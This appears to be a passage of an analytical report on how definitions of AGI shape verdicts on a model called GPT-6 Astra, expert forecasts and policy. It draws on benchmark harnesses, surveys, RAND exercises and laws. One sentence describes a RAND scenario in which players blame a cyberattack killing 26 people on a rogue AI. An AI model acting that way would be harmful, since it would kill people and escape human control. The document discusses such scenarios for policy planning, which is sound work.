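| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

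The harnesses differ in what Astra retains as it plays. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra chooses to keep, so Astra loses the rest of its reasoning every few moves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations so that Astra can reuse earlier work.

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run in the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

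The score from the Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because they all run under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. But the higher score is more relevant to what Astra can do for a customer, because a customer doesn't care whether the memory is in the model or in the software around it.

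OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9 percent, and lists this beside 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote discloses that OpenAI changed two settings for Astra, the same kind of change that OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described for Sol in July. Sol's 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, so the comparison makes Astra's improvement look larger than it was. The improvement from 7.8 to 62.7 percent is still very large.

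Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims to have reached 99.95 percent with an older model, Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 percent. If this developer's claim about its own product holds up, a nearly perfect score depended more on a good harness than on Astra.

Journalists also noticed that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6 percent, not 99.9. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, said the company's figures shifted because it reran tests under slightly different conditions in search of the highest score. A simpler explanation for this figure is that the model scored 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent at high effort, and OpenAI's stated policy is to report the best result at any effort.

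In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games, which have deterministic rules and fixed goals, cover few such skills. ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after seeing the result.

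### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was particularly impressed that Astra kept track of each game in a compact notation for objects, positions and rules. He had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of this kind. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI could yet tell. He suspected that Astra would do best where success is easy to verify, as in a game, and would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

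Marcus suggested trying Astra on ten tasks from a bet he made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). On the day of the release, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten. After Huang's post, Marcus credited Astra with one or two, according to Business Today.

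The research firm Forrester thinks AGI has arrived, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that he helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which only requires a system to match a well-educated adult, and says several tasks in the bet look more like tests of superintelligence. That criticism is fair for the screenplay, because hardly any well-educated adults could write one that good, but not for the video game, which plenty of teenagers could master in an afternoon.

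The definition Marcus helped write doesn't yet settle whether Astra is AGI either, because Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra would probably beat GPT-5's 57 percent, but 100 percent seems unlikely, partly because neither earlier model earned any points for avoiding made-up facts. Astra's error rate on OpenAI's test of this fell to 4.2 percent, but Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 51 percent on a different test, down from 92 percent for Sol.

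Memory is harder to score. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can keep notes when its working context fills up and search what came before. This might well be enough to recall an address from earlier in the day, but the tester would have to decide whether notes in the surrounding software count as the system's own memory, as with the two harnesses.

### Finished work

Astra's results on tests of desk work are mixed. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which covers multistep office workflows, compared with Sol's 18.1 percent, but it ranked lower than Sol had on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. Such tests grade the work an AI produces but don't show whether anyone uses that work.

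Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. If the first two figures applied to the same programmers, they would be doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

Some of the extra coding may have gone into making each release better. Somebody also has to review the code, test it and decide whether it is worth releasing, and these steps can become bottlenecks. Downloads are also limited because people have only so much time for new programs, so more releases may compete for the same users.

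Here too, AI's contribution depends on what we count. It looks enormous for code, modest for releases, and possibly negligible for downloads. The Charter's phrase "economically valuable" suggests counting releases or downloads, although a program that a bank writes for itself can be valuable without a single download. The study came out before Astra and concerns people working with AI, so it doesn't measure how much of a programmer's job Astra could do alone.

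### Growth and adoption

American growth was still average in May 2026, as Derek Thompson observed. Nadella's test would require world growth to more than triple from its usual rate of about 3 percent. The US Census Bureau's survey found that 22 percent of American firms used AI in July 2026, but that figure counts firms regardless of how much each one uses AI.

All these figures are from before Astra, and nobody could isolate its effect in figures for the autumn either. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations at first. For large companies on its Enterprise plan, access was off until an administrator turned it on. Astra was available on at most 28 of the third quarter's 92 days. If it had raised American output by 0.1 percent from the first day, which would have been extraordinary for new software, output for the quarter would have been 0.03 percent higher. Statisticians routinely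 revise their estimates by more than that.

Later quarters would give Astra more time to affect productivity, but other models would be in use too. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates OpenAI's release of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November, which is 75 days after the original's release. If productivity jumped in 2027, nobody could say how much of the jump was due to the original Astra.

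Building data centres also adds to GDP before the AI in them has done any work. Roytburg estimates that the largest cloud companies spend around 2 percent of American GDP a year on this. If that rose to 3 percent, it could add up to a percentage point to growth that year even if the AI turned out to be useless.

### What investors expect

Investors can react to AGI before its effects appear in economic statistics. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg to look for AGI in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates, and growth of 10 percent would mean real rates near 10 percent.

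Real rates are nowhere near that. They have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added very little. He also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT, who found that long-term government bond yields fell more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests disappointment. The fall could also reflect fear, since worried investors tend to buy government bonds, which lowers yields.

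Share prices are a worse guide. Nvidia's share price fell by 2 percent on the first day of trading after Huang's post, but AGI could lower share prices by raising interest rates. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth $82 today if the real rate is 2 percent, and only $39 if it is 10 percent. In any case, markets reflect investors' expectations of AI, which can be wrong.

### Earlier and later models

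Astra was not the first model that people called AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had called GPT-4 AGI because of its breadth, and Astra is at least as broad. Huang had already declared AGI in March 2026, using podcaster Lex Fridman's definition of an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. In *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, Jacobs (2026) quotes Huang's qualification, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." Huang had in mind something like an app that is popular for a few months, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

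That spring Brockman was more cautious than Huang. He said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, and expected AGI within a couple of years. He defined AGI as an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for. This leaves out physical work, which the Charter's definition appears to include.

Other people were saying on X that GPT-5.3 and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, were already AGI. Todd answered in *Do we already have AGI?* that they failed four prominent definitions, including those of OpenAI, Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues. One of his reasons was that the best models couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game. By July OpenAI was reporting that Sol had beaten one, so at least part of his case was out of date within months. He also cited weaknesses in projects that take more than a couple of days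 and in learning from experience over more than about a week, which are harder to dismiss.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus noted that only a minority of firms reported meaningful returns from AI, which he found hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But early electric motors also brought poor returns, so poor returns are much stronger evidence against a claim of AGI based on its effects than against one based on cognitive ability.

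In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which topped Artificial Analysis's general index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick says the model "almost" meets his own definition of AGI, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He acknowledges that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

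Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. That is a lot of competent work from one request, but the business would need paying subscribers to pass even a small version of Fridman's test.

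### The verdicts

These verdicts are for Astra as OpenAI sells it, including the software that manages its memory.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | At least as broad as GPT-4 | Yes |
| Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | No agreed list of tasks | Cannot yet be judged |
| Well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score, and it still makes up facts | Probably not |
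| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | 99.9 percent, but on one kind of game | Cannot yet be judged |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Mixed results on desk work, no physical work | Probably not |
| A company worth $1 billion (Fridman) | No known example | Not so far |
| Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits (the reported 2023 agreement) | Only forecasts could show this | Cannot yet be judged |
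| World growth of 10 percent (Nadella) | Ordinary American growth before the release, and bond markets expect nothing close | No |
| Tenfold faster growth if people used it wherever profitable (Cotra) | Nobody has used it that widely | Cannot yet be judged |
| A transition like the Industrial Revolution (Karnofsky's rough definition) | None so far, but it could take decades | Cannot yet be judged |

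## How definitions change forecasts

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on its definition as much as the verdicts on Astra do. The best evidence is a survey in which AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart when asked two questions about almost the same event.

### Two questions about human work

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. The response rate was 15 percent, according to the preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

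Of these researchers, 1,714 forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive. Grace and colleagues define this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 forecast the "full automation of labour", the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

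AI Impacts has run the survey four times. The table shows the year by which respondents as a group gave each event a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The results were more than 18 months old when they came out in 2026. The response rate was 10 percent. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues surveyed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the surveys as very similar, apart from some added questions and the expansion from two venues to six in 2023, so the dates are roughly comparable.

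### How the answers become a date

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

The survey's date is the year by which the average probability of HLMI reaches 50 percent, which can differ from the middle respondent's date. If three people give HLMI a 70, 50 and 0 percent chance of arriving by 2040, the middle person's date is 2040. But the average probability is only 40 percent, so the survey's date would be later.

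Averaging respondents' forecasts gives people who answer "never" a lot of influence. Grace and colleagues entered such answers as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents think an event will never happen, the average probability reaches 50 percent only when the others average 62.5 percent. A minority who believe that some occupation will always need a person could therefore delay the forecast date for full automation by decades.

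The form of the question also affects forecasts. Half the respondents estimated the years by which HLMI would reach fixed probabilities, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. Sarma and colleagues say in their RAND report that such framing effects shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, but for HLMI the difference was 17 years.

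### Capability or deployment?

The instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption, applied to both the HLMI and full automation questions, so both concern capability. People often misread the gap between the two as the time it takes businesses to adopt AI, as Sarma and colleagues do in their summary when they write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

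By these definitions, full automation should not come later than HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation might even come slightly earlier, since it requires only that people could build the machines.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. To the extent that the two questions describe the same event, they regard it as a framing effect. They and the preprint suggest several explanations:

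- **Disruption.** Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain much of the gap only if many respondents thought a disruption was likely.
- **Examples.** Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Somebody who has just thought of a very hard case may well give a later date.
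- **Physical work.** Respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- **Adoption.** Some respondents may have taken full automation to require adoption, despite the instruction.

The answers about which occupations would be automated last count against the explanation about physical work. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands, came third with 56.

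If the explanation about adoption is right, the RAND summary describes what some respondents had in mind, but not what the survey asked. In a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues treat the gap as a framing effect, but they mistakenly quote Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which requires AI to do only "most" professions. This mistake makes the gap look much less strange than it is, because a long delay between AI doing most professions and doing all of them would be easy to understand.

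The gap is also much smaller for early arrival. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and full automation a 10 percent chance by 2037. Someone preparing for the possibility of early arrival would therefore face a gap of ten years rather than 69.

Respondents also forecast when AI could do specific tasks, such as folding laundry. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 32 such tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI moved by 13 years and the date for full automation by 48. The task dates moved less partly because most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, which left less room for change. It may also be easier to have a stable opinion about a specific task than about all human work.

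### Three definitions of HLMI

Müller and Bostrom introduced the term HLMI for a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. According to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, they wanted a new term because existing ones, including AGI, might associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

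Grace's surveys kept the term but made the definition much stricter. An AI that matched typical workers in 60 percent of professions but cost twice their wages would count as HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition. It would fail all three of Grace's conditions, which require AI to do every task, do it better than people and do it more cheaply. Anyone who forecasts both should therefore give Müller and Bostrom's HLMI the earlier date.

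*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a third definition, called "human-level machine intelligence". Machines reach this level when they can "collectively" do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks come from O*NET, an American database of occupations. This definition fixes a base year, and the word "collectively" lets many narrow programs qualify together. OpenAI's Charter leaves both points open.

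Müller and Bostrom's survey and Grace's also differ in who answered, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the definitions. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited AI researchers. People who attend a conference on AGI may expect it sooner than other AI researchers.

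### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast events and receive scores for accuracy. It has two well-known questions about AGI. On 26 July 2026, its question list showed median dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900.

In both questions, a single system has to pass four tests:

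| Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|
| Pass as human in a typed conversation | Pass as human for two hours while judges try to expose it |
| Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Answer exam questions in many subjects |
| Do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test | Solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews |
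| Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge | Assemble a complicated model car, using a robot |

The date that counts is when somebody has built the system, tested it and announced the result. A system might therefore have all the abilities for some time before it qualifies, because nobody has tested it.

Sarma and colleagues think Metaculus dates are probably earlier than survey dates because a forecasting website needs checkable criteria. Such criteria make the target narrower, and narrower targets are usually easier to reach. They also report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

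However, the model car criterion requires a robot, which makes it harder in that respect than the many definitions of AGI that leave out physical work.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its forecasts of AGI from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

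1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition is stricter than Grace's HLMI in one way, because the AI has to beat very good professionals. It is easier to meet in other ways, because the AI can skip physical work and a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and can cost more than a human worker.

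An AI could meet the panel's definition of AGI without meeting the Metaculus definition of a general AI system, or the reverse. An AI that excelled at every desk job but couldn't control a robot would be AGI under the panel's definition but wouldn't pass the Metaculus tests. An AI that passed those tests might still give poor tax advice, and so not meet the panel's definition.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

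People tend to quote the year 2050 without its condition, that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). The overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, in about 2057 if the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions.

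The institute asked the panellists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI would arrive. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks most colleagues won't accept it until 2045, should answer 2045.

Questions that ask experts to predict what their panel will later say are easy to misreport. A comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to a related result. The institute had written as if the average expert thought rapid AI progress by 2030 had a 23 percent chance. In fact, the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that such progress had happened. An expert who was certain of rapid progress could still have answered 23 percent if they thought their colleagues would be slow to notice it.

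### From capability to effects

All these dates are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts capability and deployment separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2034. He also gives a 50 percent chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI actually does half of these jobs, will be shorter than ten years. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs.

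Adding the two medians gives about 2044 as the year when AI is deployed in half of knowledge work. The sum isn't exactly the combined median, but it is close enough for comparison.

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how soon technological progress would speed up dramatically after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrived. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that it would do so within two years and an 80 percent chance within 30. AI researchers therefore mostly expect HLMI to have large effects eventually, but not immediately.

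Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI as she defined it, though Sarma and colleagues call this her date for "AGI". Economists forecasting economic growth gave a median of only 2.5 percent a year for 2045–2049.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast how large AI's impact would be in 2040, using a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10, the highest, is for changes as large as the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8 and 35 percent to levels 9 and 10 combined.

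By the same calculation as before, the experts gave AGI only about a 20 percent chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). So they seem to think an impact as large as agriculture's is more likely than AGI by 2040. This could be because they agree with Karnofsky that AI can transform the world without matching people at everything. But the figures for impact are averages and the figures for AGI are medians, and "technology of the millennium" is open to interpretation.

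The table puts the main forecasts side by side.

| Target | Stage | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI in Grace's surveys: every task, better and more cheaply | Capability | AI researchers, 2023 and 2024 | 2047, then 2042 |
| Full automation of labour: every occupation, better and more cheaply | Capability | AI researchers, 2023 and 2024 | 2116, then 2098 |
| Weakly general AI: four tests | Capability, once announced | Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
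| First general AI system: four harder tests | Capability, once announced | Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AGI that beats very good professionals at desk work | Capability, once on sale | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same | Capability, once on sale | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | Capability | Scott Alexander | 2034 |
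| AI that does half of knowledge-work jobs | Deployment | Scott Alexander | About 2044 |
| AI that would make growth ten times as fast | Potential transformation | Cotra's model, 2020 | About 2050 |
| American economic growth, 2045–2049 | Transformation | Economists, 2025–2026 | 2.5 percent a year |

### When forecasters only seem to disagree

Alexander predicts that AGI will probably arrive by 2034, but that AI probably won't do half of knowledge work until about 2044. If these forecasts came from two different people, they would sound like a disagreement.

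Forecasters can also seem to agree when they don't. Cotra's model and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts both arrived at about 2050. But Cotra was forecasting software that could make the world economy grow around 30 percent a year, while the experts were forecasting software that beats very good professionals at desk work. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 but doubts that growth will ever exceed 5 percent could agree with the experts but not with Cotra.

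It is harder to say how much of the 18-year gap between Metaculus and the experts comes from their different definitions, because the forecasters also differ. The best test would be to ask the same people both questions. If they gave 2032 for the Metaculus tests and 2050 for the panel's definition of AGI, the gap would be entirely due to definitions.

In the following comparisons, where only one thing changed at a time, the question affected the forecast date much more than who answered it. Replacing experts with superforecasters moved the panel's date by three years. Changing the form of the HLMI question moved the date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years.

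### When they really disagree

People given the same definition of AGI can still disagree about what its words mean. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The survey described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22 percent thought AGI already existed, and 4 percent thought nobody could ever build it. The sample is small, but such a spread is to be expected when respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as a "wide range."

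A numerical target leaves far less room for differing interpretations. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would reach 80 percent success on software tasks in METR's benchmark that take a human expert eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. These dates can't all be right, and clarifying the terms wouldn't reconcile them.

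New results can change forecasts. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, and the median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Sarma and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If the 80 percent figure rose at the same rate, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, sooner than any of the three groups expected.

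*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent for scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so some of the doubt seems to be about whether AI will become that good at research.

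*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier paper on the institute's panel, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts all answered the same questions, so better definitions could remove only the disagreement that came from interpreting those questions differently.

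Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. They think the central dispute is whether existing methods can reach AGI with just more computing power and data. In the Cybernews survey, 52 percent of researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26 percent thought they might be. Sarma and colleagues expect the most useful evidence to come from models that cost at least $10 billion to train. If those models still fail at unfamiliar kinds of problem, the case for needing a breakthrough will be much stronger.

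## How definitions change policy

Forecasters can publish separate dates for separate definitions of AGI, but officials in a crisis have to act on one idea of what it is. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put players in that position. They usually act as members of the US National Security Council and have two hours to agree on what to recommend to the president.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a two-stage scenario. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asks for government support, because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims is AGI.

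Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, describes the players across the whole series as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. By October 2025, the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on a different scenario, lists 50 players in four runs. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. If the players in Two Moonshots were similar, the results are better evidence of how experts argue about AGI than of how a cabinet would decide.

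The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players most worried about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those most worried about safety would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

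A player's definition of AGI could change how much a short lead seems to matter. Smith and colleagues mention two common approaches, one that defines AGI as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, and another that emphasises how quickly the AI could become superhuman. If AGI means AI that quickly becomes superhuman, a lead of a few weeks might be decisive. If it means AI that matches people, the American company has the equivalent of a large supply of good workers, but still has to find useful work for them. A player who shared Nadella's definition could almost ignore the Chinese deadline, since no programme is likely to raise world growth to 10 percent within a year.

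Sarma and colleagues write that recommendations "varied dramatically" with the definition and the time available. The summary by Predd and colleagues supports the link but not the word "dramatically", because it doesn't give how many players held each view. The exercise also can't show that definitions caused the advice. Players brought their own definitions, and someone who already wanted a race with China might favour a definition that makes the race urgent. RAND could test this by randomly assigning each group a definition.

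The companion scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players advised military preparations against China if they thought it was responsible, but advised seeking its help if they blamed a rogue AI. Investigators could eventually establish who launched such an attack, but no intelligence about the American company's system could establish whether it was AGI as long as the players meant different things by the term. They would have done better to ask what the system could do and how soon a rival could match it.

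In Robot Insurgency, players also looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was responsible, such as protecting power and water systems. The closest equivalent in Two Moonshots is the ability to check technical claims about AI, which a government needs under any definition of AGI. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants at a meeting, including members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, called AGI a contested concept and thought the risks would emerge as AI gained particular abilities, not at a single milestone.

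### Acting too late and too early

Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different policies. They think safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, while labour policy can respond to what happens in the economy.

Suppose that in 2027 there is an AI that can break into the control systems of power stations, and that it comes into wide use in 2029 and raises national productivity in 2033. If the government waits until productivity rises to regulate such systems, it acts six years after somebody could first have used one to cause a blackout.

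Income support can start too early if a law ties it to AI's test performance rather than to job losses. Suppose a law pays $1,000 a month to 10 million office workers as soon as an AI passes a set of professional exams in a laboratory. The AI passes in 2027, but employers don't replace many people until 2035. By then the government has spent $960 billion, mostly on people who still had their jobs.

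Acting too late can do more harm than acting too early. Suppose security precautions cost $1 billion a year and would prevent $25 billion a year in expected losses if a dangerous AI existed. They are worth paying for if the chance that such an AI exists is more than 4 percent (1/25), so a government should often take them before it is sure. Delay is less harmful with income support, because a late payment can still repair much of the damage, although it won't get a family its house back.

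Sarma and colleagues group education with labour policy because, they argue, economic effects leave more time to observe and adjust. That seems doubtful for education. A student who starts medical school this year will not finish training for about a decade, and a government that waits to see which medical jobs survive can't give her those years back. Education policy therefore has to rely on forecasts, even poor ones.

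### Who checks the claim

There is still a good argument for waiting for effects. Government statisticians count jobs and output, and an AI company can't do much to change the figures. Claims about capability often rest on tests that the developer ran itself. Even when an outside body runs the test, the result can depend on details of the set-up. Astra, for example, scored 62.7 percent with one set-up and 99.9 percent with another on the same games.

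Developers also have reasons to overstate or understate what their systems can do. The company in Two Moonshots announced AGI while asking for government support, so it had a reason to exaggerate. If AGI triggered strict regulation instead, the same company would have a reason to find some task its system couldn't do.

Public tests don't solve the problem for long. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that questions from widely used tests have turned up in training data. They recommend that governments and charities pay evaluators outside the leading companies to keep some questions secret and regularly write new ones.

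Economic effects are harder to fake than test results, but people can still dispute what caused them. If a bank cuts 5,000 jobs, employment statistics include the cuts but don't show whether the reason was AI, high interest rates or a bad merger. An AI could also do serious damage before it has any visible economic effect. In that case, because developers' tests are unreliable, governments have a reason to run better tests rather than wait for economic evidence.

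The US government has begun to define frontier AI models by their cyber capabilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The results determine how capable a model must be to get a special frontier designation. The main advantage of a secret test is that developers will find it hard to train for. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

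### What official texts define

Some official texts use the term AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for more advanced AI, including AGI.

Laws that bind companies tend to cover categories other than AGI. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, regulates "frontier" models. The table gives the RAISE Act's wording as the legislature passed it in June 2025, but the state has since amended the act.

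The table also includes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026.

| Text | Key words | What they refer to | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, 2024 | "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" | Cognition | Advice to Congress |
| EU AI Act | "displays significant generality"; extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Range of abilities, computing power | Binds companies |
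| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; "critical harm" | Computing power, specific harms | Binds companies |
| Executive order of June 2026 | "advanced cyber capabilities" | One dangerous ability | Instructs agencies |
| White House Accord, 2026 | "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" | Specific harms | Voluntary |

None of the texts in the table refers to the share of work AI can do or to economic growth.

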